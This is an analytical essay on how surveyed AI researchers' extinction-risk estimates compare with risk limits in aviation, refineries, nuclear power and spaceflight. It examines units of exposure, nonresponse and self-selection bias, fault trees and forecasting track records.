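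A risk per century or per year is not comparable with a risk per flight, because a flight is a unit of exposure and people differ in how many they take. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. At that rate, someone who takes two flights a year has a yearly risk of 1 in 15 million, while a flight attendant who works on 200 has a yearly risk of 1 in 150,000. The same extinction risk from AI, 0.105 percent a year, is about 16,000 times the passenger's risk but only about 160 times the flight attendant's.

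ESPAI asks about everything a technology might do over a century or longer. If a survey asked aircraft engineers a similarly broad question, such as the chance that at least one airliner would crash and kill everyone on board in the next 100 years, they would have to say nearly 100 percent. They would look far more pessimistic than AI researchers, even though their answer would not mean that taking a flight was dangerous.

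### Five Dreamliners a day

Some comparisons use an industry's safety record or risk tolerance standard instead of engineers' opinions. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, does this in his January 2026 article. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. According to Noetel, experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from commercial aviation, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. He compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

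The article doesn't show its calculation, and University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) only refers readers to a technical report on the survey. But it's possible to reconstruct the calculation. Noetel puts commercial aviation deaths at about 150 a year. Four thousand times that is 600,000 a year, or roughly 1,640 a day, which is five aircraft carrying about 330 people each.

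The 600,000 probably comes from the forecasting tournament. Noetel says that forecasters put catastrophic AI risk at between 2 and 12 percent by 2100, and those are the tournament's medians for superforecasters and AI specialists. Its definition of a catastrophe begins at the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Multiplying 2.13 percent by 800 million and spreading the result over 75 years gives only about 1,500 times aviation's toll. Adding the tournament's extinction forecasts brings both of Noetel's figures within reach:

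| Step | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe × 800 million deaths | 2.13% → 17 million | 12% → 96 million |
| Chance of extinction × 8 billion deaths | 0.38% → 30 million | 3% → 240 million |
| Expected deaths a year over 75 years | 630,000 | 4.5 million |
| Divided by 150 aviation deaths a year | 4,200 | 30,000 |

This calculation counts extinctions twice, since they are also catastrophes, but correcting for that only lowers the results to about 3,900 and 28,000. It is a reconstruction, and Noetel may have used another method, but its results are close enough to both published figures to suggest he did something similar.

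If so, his method handles the units fairly well. Both sides of the comparison are worldwide deaths per year, and the division doesn't use the risk per flight. The difficulty is the word "expected", because almost all of the 600,000 yearly deaths come from a small chance of a single catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions or billions of people. In the most likely future, the number is zero every year. Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but the forecasts cover the rest of the century. He also describes the forecasters as people with proven records in prediction tournaments, which is true of the superforecasters who gave the 2 percent estimate but not of the AI specialists who gave the 12 percent estimate.

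The safety standard in this comparison comes from a survey of the Australian public, and it too seems to depend on the question. Nearly all respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying, but only half refused a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life. That risk is far higher than aviation's standard would allow, so many people who say they want AI to be as safe as flying may accept much less safety when they can see a benefit.

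### A refinery's limits

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, made a related comparison in December 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published it in a series for individual opinions. The article explains how oil and gas companies plot each hazard on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. They normally state likelihood per year, in tenfold steps.

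The highest risk the industry routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing one person. The engineer compares this to an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts more risk for crewed spaceflight, with a limit of a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission. The review places ESPAI's 5 to 10 percent figure for AI on the same grid, under human extinction.

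Five percent is 500 times the refinery's limit of 1 in 10,000. But the engineer concedes that 5 percent describes the total risk from a whole field, while the refinery's limit applies to one hazard in one year. Spread evenly over a century, 5 percent becomes 0.051 percent a year, only about five times the refinery's limit, so most of the apparent gap in likelihood disappears. The difference in severity remains, between one death and eight billion, and is ample reason to treat the risk differently. Companies demand far lower probabilities when a leak might poison a nearby city than when it might kill one worker.

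The review's better comparison is with the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the Manhattan Project. Some scientists there feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. Compton decided that he would leave if the chance was higher than 3 in a million, a limit about 17,000 times lower than 5 percent. His limit applied to a single event that would also have caused human extinction, so the units match fairly well. But it was one man's personal limit, for a danger that physicists could calculate. It was also the risk he would accept, while 5 percent is the risk that AI researchers believe exists, and a researcher who gives that estimate may find it unacceptable too.

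Industrial limits usually apply to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The engineer treats the survey figure as inherent risk, the risk if nobody takes any precautions, and then estimates how much a ban on superintelligence and a huge investment in alignment research might reduce it. But ESPAI doesn't ask respondents to assume there are no safeguards. Anyone who answers 5 percent has presumably allowed for the precautions they expect people to take. The figure is therefore closer to a residual risk, and the comparison with industrial limits is worse for AI than the review suggests.

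Its main conclusion, that a mature industry would stop work at once, can hold even if the survey greatly overestimates the risk. A true risk a thousand times lower than 5 percent would still be 17 times Compton's limit. Of the wording effects described here, only the one-in-X effect is big enough to bring the estimate below that limit. There is also no agreed limit for AI to replace Compton's. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, wrote that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

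### What counts as a catastrophe

The 272 experts in the Delphi study put most of the AI risks they assessed above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, assuming business as usual. When Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, presented the study in June 2026, he said that risks at that level would be "intolerable" in nuclear power or aviation (University of Queensland, 2026).

Whether he is right depends on what the experts meant by a catastrophe. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The top level began at a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or harms such as a global collapse of democracy. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest average for that level, at 21.5 percent. An expert with no idea what to expect who split the points evenly would have put 20 percent there.

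The financial threshold was originally 10 billion dollars. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that the team raised it after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. Under the original definition, the right answer for those risks would have been close to 100 percent. The change also left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of 50 billion dollars now fits neither category.

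The threshold for deaths matters at least as much. The Delphi study compares its results with forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths and the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The Delphi panel's 21.5 percent is about 60 times the top of that range. The study attributes the difference to its more lenient definition, but this may not be the whole explanation, because the two groups contained different people and the Delphi experts had volunteered to assess AI risks.

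Thompson's comparison is sound for deaths. At 150 deaths a year, commercial aviation would take more than 6,000 years to kill a million people, so a 10 percent chance of a million deaths within five years would far exceed what the industry tolerates. The comparison is much less clear for financial harm. The study acknowledges that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and it calls 10 percent a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. A safety regulator usually fixes the consequence first, such as the loss of an aircraft, and then decides how often it may happen. The panel's percentages group a million deaths with an extremely expensive wave of fraud, and no regulator would set a single limit for both.

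## Who enters a field and who answers its surveys

Even a carefully worded survey only collects answers from people who chose the field, stayed in it and agreed to respond. Each of those choices can depend on how dangerous a person thinks the technology is. If worried people avoid reactor design but eagerly answer surveys about AI, reactor designers and AI researchers will give different answers even when their technologies are equally dangerous.

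### Joining and leaving

Occupational self-selection is the tendency of people to enter or leave a field partly because of what they think of its risks. A student who thinks reactors are dangerous is unlikely to spend years learning to design one, so nuclear engineers probably started their careers with lower risk estimates than their classmates. Kestin and Soares suggest in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that career selection could similarly bias AI researchers' risk estimates downwards.

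Who enters a field can have a large effect on its average estimate of risk. Suppose 200 of 1,000 graduates put the chance of disaster from a new technology at 30 percent and the other 800 put it at 2 percent, for a mean of 7.6 percent. If three quarters of the worried graduates choose other work and everyone else joins, the mean within the field is 3.6 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

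This kind of selection may have been weaker in AI than in nuclear engineering. Anyone who entered nuclear engineering after 1986 could have known about Chernobyl. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a shift in public awareness of AI issues in 2023, when the median respondent had already worked in their area for five years. Many respondents must have chosen AI without giving much thought to extinction. If so, AI has kept more of its potential pessimists, and its researchers would give higher risk estimates than nuclear engineers would for an equal hazard.

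Worry can also draw people into a field. Someone troubled by plane crashes might become an aerospace engineer to prevent them, and many AI safety researchers chose their work for a similar reason. But safety researchers can't make up much of ESPAI's sample. In 2023, only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community.

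The effect of departures on the estimates is less clear. Coxon resigned over the danger, and SMARTmania reports that Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Such departures lower the average estimate among those who remain. But a high estimate can also be a reason to stay, as it is for Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, who believes his work reduces the risk. An aircraft engineer with doubts about a design might also stay to help reduce the risk, though one who thought flying was hopelessly unsafe would have little reason to stay.

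A few well-known cases can't show which tendency is stronger. Seniority provides a rough test, because if worried people steadily left AI, those with long careers should be less worried than newcomers. In the peer-reviewed paper on ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave for an extremely bad outcome. This counts against a large loss of worried researchers but doesn't rule one out, since senior researchers entered the field in a different period and might have started with different views.

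Who answers a survey also depends on how it selects people. ESPAI selects them by their recent publications, so a researcher who leaves a company in protest and publishes from a university remains eligible, whereas a survey of an aircraft manufacturer's staff would miss anyone who had resigned.

Self-selection into a profession doesn't bias a survey meant to find out what its members think. It becomes a problem when someone uses the answers to judge how dangerous the technology is or how expertise changes people's opinions. In the surveys of nuclear scientists, those in private laboratories saw lower risks than those in universities. Scientists who already saw less risk may have been more likely to join private laboratories, or their experience at work may have shaped their views.

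### What the missing answers can hide

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Its size follows from simple arithmetic. If *r* is the response rate, the mean for everyone invited is *r* times the respondents' mean plus (1 − *r*) times the mean that nonrespondents would have given. Subtracting this from the respondents' mean leaves:

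bias = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

A low response rate therefore doesn't bias a survey by itself. If respondents and nonrespondents hold the same views, the bias is zero even when only 1 percent reply. A lower rate increases the bias from any difference between them, and researchers can't calculate that difference from the survey because the nonrespondents' mean is unknown.

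About 10 percent of those invited replied to ESPAI's 2024 round, and Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2 percent across all three versions of the extinction question. If the nonrespondents would have averaged 8 points less, the bias would be 0.9 × 8, or 7.2 points, and the mean for everyone invited would be 11 percent. If a survey of nuclear engineers got replies from 70 percent, about the rate in the nuclear waste survey, and its nonrespondents were also 8 points less worried, the bias would be only 2.4 points. The difference in response rates alone would make the AI researchers appear 4.8 points more worried than the nuclear engineers.

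The same reasoning gives the widest possible range for the share of AI researchers who see at least a 10 percent risk. In the 2024 round, 51 percent of respondents gave an answer that high, or about 5 percent of everyone invited (0.10 × 51). The true share is 5 percent if no nonrespondent would have given at least 10 percent, and 95 percent if all of them would have. The width of this range is always 1 − *r*, the share of those invited who did not respond. In the nuclear waste survey, a quarter of responding scientists saw at least "a lot of risk" in permanent storage, and even a 70 percent response rate leaves a range from about 18 to 48 percent.

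Nobody believes the extremes. To get a narrower range, we have to assume something about the people who didn't reply, and it is best to state the assumption openly. The table shows the results of several assumptions for the 2024 round:

| Assumption about nonrespondents | Share of everyone invited who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| None would give at least 10% | 5% |
| They are half as likely as respondents to do so | 28% |
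| Their share is within 10 points of respondents' | 42–60% |
| A tenth refused because they think the risk is low, and the rest resemble respondents | 46% |
| They are the same as respondents | 51% |
| All would give at least 10% | 95% |

A little evidence supports the assumption about a tenth refusing. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 of the nearly 18,000 nonrespondents did so. Two of the 12 said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts says this tiny poll suggests that about 10 percent of nonrespondents might have had such motives, but thinks the real share is probably lower.

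Safety researchers may also be more willing to reply. In a harsh test, 10.3 percent of the 2024 respondents have a particular interest in the subject, the same share as in 2023, all of them put the risk at 10 percent or more, and no nonrespondents have such an interest. If a tenth also refused because they think the risk is low, the share of the field that sees a risk of 10 percent or more would fall to about 42 percent, which is less than half but still a large minority.

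Nonresponse matters more for some claims than for others. Among respondents, 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or more. For at least half of everyone invited to the survey to hold that view, the share among nonrespondents could be only about one point lower. The claim that at least half put the risk at 1 percent or more is much safer. About three quarters of respondents did so, and the claim would hold even if only 48 percent of nonrespondents agreed.

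### AI Impacts' checks

In 2023 AI Impacts tried both to reduce nonresponse bias and to look for it. It sent 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 bounced. Figures in the paper by Grace and colleagues show what happened to the rest:

| What the person did | Number |
|---|---|
| Did not open the survey | 15,189 |
| Opened it but answered nothing | 492 |
| Answered something but did not finish | 128 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

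The large group at the top contains most of the potential for bias, and several of the checks don't reach it.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People who don't know that a survey asks about extinction can't refuse because of it, so it is unlikely that most of the 15,189 stayed away for that reason. However, the emails named the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so some recipients could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022 AI Impacts tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though it says this was not a careful experiment. The phrase "future of AI" may also appeal most to people who enjoy speculating about the subject, and they could be unusually hopeful or unusually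 worried.

The 492 people who opened the survey and left are a smaller concern. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who answered the question about AI advances in general, 47 percent put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Even if everyone who left did so because they found the risk absurd, including them would lower that share only to about 40 percent.

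AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. It first offered the money to one pilot group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment brings in people with no interest in the subject, so it is less likely that only enthusiasts replied. But $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid company researcher. Grace suggests offering some people much more to see whether the answers change.

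Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, and respondents answered an average of 96 percent of the ordinary questions they saw. These rates nearly rule out the possibility that many people unconcerned about AI quit when they reached the extinction questions. AI Impacts worked through a worst case in which the least concerned 5 percent left early and another 5 percent skipped the extinction question, and the median answer was still 5 percent. The check provides little evidence about people who never started, although AI Impacts argues that if many had stayed away because they expected such questions, more of those who started would have left on seeing them.

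The 2022 survey behind the aeroplane essay does much worse on this check, because only 73 percent of respondents finished it. The question about losing control came near the end, and half of those who answered it put the chance at 10 percent or more. If everyone who left early would have answered below 10 percent, the share giving at least 10 percent would fall to about 36 percent of those who started the survey. Nothing suggests this happened, but the 2023 completion rate can't be used to defend the 2022 result.

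### Who the nonrespondents were

AI Impacts looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents to its 2023 survey. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as people on average, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

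These differences affect the survey's results only if the groups also hold different views. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so having too few of them could raise the mean estimate. But the effect would be small, because women make up only about a tenth of the field. If their estimates averaged 10 points lower than men's, raising their share of the sample from 7 to 10 percent would lower the mean by 0.3 points. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, so having too few of them would make respondents look less worried than the field as a whole.

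Surveys of AI researchers seem to repeatedly miss the same kinds of people. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents to the 2016 survey had worked in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for nonrespondents, and had far fewer citations. A separate team surveyed authors in 2019 and compared respondents with 446 nonrespondents. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) reports that the respondents were less cited and more often academics, and calls the academic skew common in surveys of AI talent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which uses the same survey, rejects the hypothesis that replying was unrelated to demographic traits.

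In that 2019 survey, the median probability given to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. Response rates can't explain the gap, because about one in five people replied in 2019 and the rate was similar in 2016. A difference in who replied still could, for example if ESPAI attracts worried people. Grace (2017) wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that nearly four times as many people hadn't answered as had, and that nobody knew their views.

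The demographic checks make it unlikely that age, sex, region or employer greatly distorts the result, but they can't detect differences of opinion between people who match on every recorded trait. Such a comparison would show that Thomas Dietterich, who read the questions and declined to answer them, is a senior, highly cited academic, but not that he objected to the survey's perspective.

AI Impacts' most useful check compares respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. In the 2023 survey, some had given "very little" or only "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample, so that figure can't be due to people for whom AI risk is a cause.

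Some doubt remains, because respondents who have thought little about the subject may still differ from similar people who ignored the email. The median can also miss differences when so many people give round numbers. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates, so having too many of them could raise the mean, or the share who give at least 10 percent, without moving the median. Because the result is from 2023, it can't show that the newer median of 10 percent would also hold up, particularly as that figure is so close to the dividing line.

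### What counts as a response

Critics of the aeroplane essay objected that "half of AI researchers" meant half of the 17 percent who had replied to the survey. Grace and colleagues answer that such response rates are normal. They cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26 percent and implies a rate of about 10 percent for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. This is a fair defence of their work as survey researchers, but it doesn't address the bias, because the formula gives the same result whatever response rates other surveys get.

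A survey's response rate depends on whom the survey team counts as a respondent. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6 percent, based on the 7,595 who started the survey. Of those invited, 5,318 (5.3 percent) completed it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3 percent) after exclusions.

AI Impacts compares its own 15 percent with 4 percent for O'Donovan's survey, which makes its lead look larger than it is. AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question and leaves bounced emails out of the total. The 4 percent counts only analysed responses and divides them by every invitation. Dividing both surveys' figures by all invitations sent gives a fairer comparison:

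| What counts as a response | ESPAI, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 16.3% | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 13.8% | 4.3% |

ESPAI still has a higher response rate in every row, perhaps because it paid people and O'Donovan's team did not. Its rate for finished surveys is about two and a half times that of O'Donovan's survey, while comparing 15% with 4% gives a ratio of nearly four.

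O'Donovan and colleagues compare their 7.6 percent response rate with the 8 percent in Bao's survey of AI scientists. Bao wrote only to corresponding authors, while O'Donovan's team invited every author and concluded that this made almost no difference to the response rate. But Bao's 8 percent counts only usable replies. Counted the same way, O'Donovan's rate is between 4 and 5 percent, so inviting every author may have lowered the rate considerably.

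Nearly a quarter of the people who replied to ESPAI's 2024 round should not have been invited, which makes the response rate harder to calculate. All 2,052 replies amount to 10.3 percent of the emails sent, while the 1,580 replies from eligible people amount to 8 percent. The 8 percent figure is too low if many of the people who didn't reply were also ineligible. If the share of ineligible people was the same among everyone invited as among those who replied, the response rate for eligible people was 10.3 percent.

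Differences in how surveys define a response could mislead anyone who compares professions. Suppose an engineering society and an AI survey both report a response rate of 8 percent, but the first rate counts people who completed the survey and the second counts people who opened it. The AI survey is missing a larger share of answers, which leaves more room for bias. The response rate in the formula has to be the share of eligible people whose answers are included in the average.

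### An audience at Harvard

A high response rate doesn't help if the people invited have already selected themselves. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered the survey beforehand, a response rate of about 72 percent and nearly five times ESPAI's in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 respondents whose answers from before and after the talk could be matched.

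Their median before the talk was around 50 percent, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. This is probably because people who come out in the evening to hear about a book with that title are mostly worried already, so their views shouldn't be taken as typical of engineers.

Self-selection probably doesn't account for the whole gap. For the Harvard question, respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out some ways the danger might pass. They also had to choose among seven ranges, five of them above 20 percent.

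Answers to another question are easier to compare because the wording was the same in all the surveys. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70 percent agreed, as did only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. However, opinion may have shifted by 2026, and only four of the 89 people were undergraduates.

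Before the talk, the audience's estimates had no significant relationship to how much people had already heard about the arguments. Those who had heard little gave estimates about as high as those who had heard a lot, so the the decision to attend was what they had in common. The talk and discussion raised the mean by 6 points, much less than the 34 points that already separated this audience from the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

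## What each group knows about failure in its own field

Knowing the arguments made little difference to the Harvard audience's estimates, which would be unacceptable in a reactor's safety analysis. An engineer who says that a cooling system will fail once in 40,000 years has to show where the number came from, and a regulator can check each step, whereas ESPAI's respondents only have to enter a percentage.

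### Building a probability from parts

Engineers can't wait 40,000 years to see whether a reactor loses its cooling, so they calculate the likelihood from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. They use a diagram called a fault tree, with the disaster at the top and the events that could cause it below. These events are joined by AND if they all have to happen and by OR if any one is enough. Engineers keep splitting events into their causes until they have a record of how often each event at the bottom happens.

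In a hypothetical reactor, the cooling pumps need electricity. They lose power only if the grid fails AND the backup fails. The backup fails if both diesel generators fail to start OR the switch that connects them to the pumps breaks.

| Event | Source of the number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grid fails | Operating records: once in 20 years | 0.05 a year |
| One diesel fails to start | 20 failures in 1,000 test starts | 0.02 |
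| Both diesels fail to start | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Switch breaks | Component tests: once in 10,000 uses | 0.0001 |
| Backup fails | 0.0004 + 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Pumps lose power | 0.05 × 0.0005 | 0.000025 a year |

AND multiplies the probabilities and OR adds them, at least approximately when they are small. The answer is 1 in 40,000 a year.

The multiplication assumes that the two diesels fail independently, but they may share a manufacturer, a mechanic and a tank of bad fuel. If one diesel failure in twenty disables both machines, the yearly risk nearly triples, to about 1 in 14,000. Leaving a branch out of the tree can cause a far larger error. If a flood cuts off the grid and disables both generators once in 1,000 years, the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 930, and the flood accounts for over nine tenths of it. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake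 cut the plant's outside power, the tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators and three reactors melted down.

People have drawn similar trees for AI. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, gave each a probability between 40 and 95 percent, and multiplied them to get about 5 percent. He later raised the total to more than 10 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor, but the 0.02 for a diesel comes from a thousand test starts, while Carlsmith's inputs are his own judgements. ESPAI doesn't ask respondents to break down their estimates this way. Portfolio notes that ESPAI itself warns that experts' accuracy is uncertain for a risk without precedent.

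If a part has survived *n* trials without failing, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its chance of failing in each trial is below about 3/*n*. By that rule, 300 AI models released without causing human extinction would put the risk below about 1 percent per model. But the rule only works if the next model resembles the last 300, and people who worry about extinction expect that it won't.

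### Engineers have been badly wrong too

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew had ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers the lower ones. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

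NASA's managers had a failure record to consult. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. The count included early flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested a failure rate of 1 in 50 for a mature rocket, and perhaps slightly below 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and argued that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

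NASA officials also misread the shuttle's own record. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals weren't designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 percent if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

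Some of NASA's engineers put the chance of disaster at about 1 percent per flight for the Space Shuttle, which was already carrying people. This is a problem for the aeroplane comparison, which assumes that engineers would put the chance far below 10 percent. The NASA engineers were judging a risk to seven people, not eight billion, but their estimate is much closer to AI researchers' answers than to the figures people usually imagine for aerospace. The estimates Feynman heard also varied enormously depending on whom in the organisation he asked.

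Civil engineers did no better in a test that Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke reported in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976). They asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be built on a clay foundation before the clay gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained the actual failure height.

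Seven well-calibrated engineers making independent errors would all miss only once in 128 tries. These engineers were judging the same embankment, so a feature of the clay could have misled several of them at once, which makes the result weaker evidence against them than 1 in 128 suggests. Still, they were leading specialists working on an ordinary structure, and their ranges were too narrow, though they at least learned this from the result.

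### The certainty trough

NASA's engineers were more worried than its managers, as Donald MacKenzie's theory about closeness to a technology might have predicted. MacKenzie studied the people who built and used guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and described a pattern he called the certainty trough. Uncertainty about a technology starts high among the people who make it, falls among committed users one step away, and rises again among outsiders who distrust it or favour a rival.

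The shuttle fits the certainty trough only partly. Feynman recorded four estimates of the chance of failure for the main engines alone. Managers gave 1 in 100,000, engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, gave 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre gave 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The engines' makers therefore saw less risk than the people checking their work, which a commercial stake would explain better than the trough does. The trough also concerns how certain people are, which these figures don't show, since a person can be quite certain that a risk is 1 in 100.

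O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI fits MacKenzie's idea, but they don't report a test of it. A test would need to compare how uncertain people are with how closely they work with AI. The survey asked respondents how much their job involved AI, and 75 percent said mostly, while 20 percent said somewhat. But O'Donovan and colleagues don't compare the two groups' uncertainty.

The closest thing to a measure of uncertainty in their paper suggests that researchers are less uncertain than the public. When asked what AI companies should be allowed to train their models on, 5 percent of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 percent in a survey of the British public. This doesn't refute MacKenzie, because most of the public is on the far side of the trough, where he expects uncertainty to be high again.

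To find the trough, O'Donovan's team would have needed to survey people in the middle, such as executives who have staked a company on AI systems that somebody else built. MacKenzie's idea comes from missiles and plausibly applies to AI, but none of these surveys has tested that yet. If it does apply, a survey of people who write papers would miss the calmest group.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

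AI researchers also make predictions that events can check. The 2022 forecasting tournament contained 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
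|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts may have been closer only because they expect technologies in general to advance quickly. They were also more optimistic about green technology, and there they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either couldn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the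 current trend.

Later forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the article that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five.

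On at least one measure, the experts had lost their lead over superforecasters by spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of how long a software task AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

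The newest scoring is by Todd (2026), a member of that panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he judges that superforecasters and the public most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that progress would be rapid, so his ranking is less neutral than the institute's scores.

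One of Todd's examples is a forecast by ESPAI's own respondents. In December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd says formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the forecast was badly wrong, and it came from the same group whose median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent.

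Forecasters who expect AI to be dangerous have done fairly well on short-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something "extremely bad". Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They overestimated progress on one coding test, underestimated it on a cybersecurity test, and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

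The question closest to danger was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" in 2025. The forecasters gave that a 30 percent chance, and it happened. Epoch counts this as an underestimate, but about three in ten events given a 30 percent chance should happen, so one such event is weak evidence about calibration.

### From benchmarks to extinction

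The Forecasting Research Institute found no link in the tournament's data between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So even if AI experts were better than superforecasters at predicting AI's progress, that may not be a reason to prefer their estimates of extinction risk.

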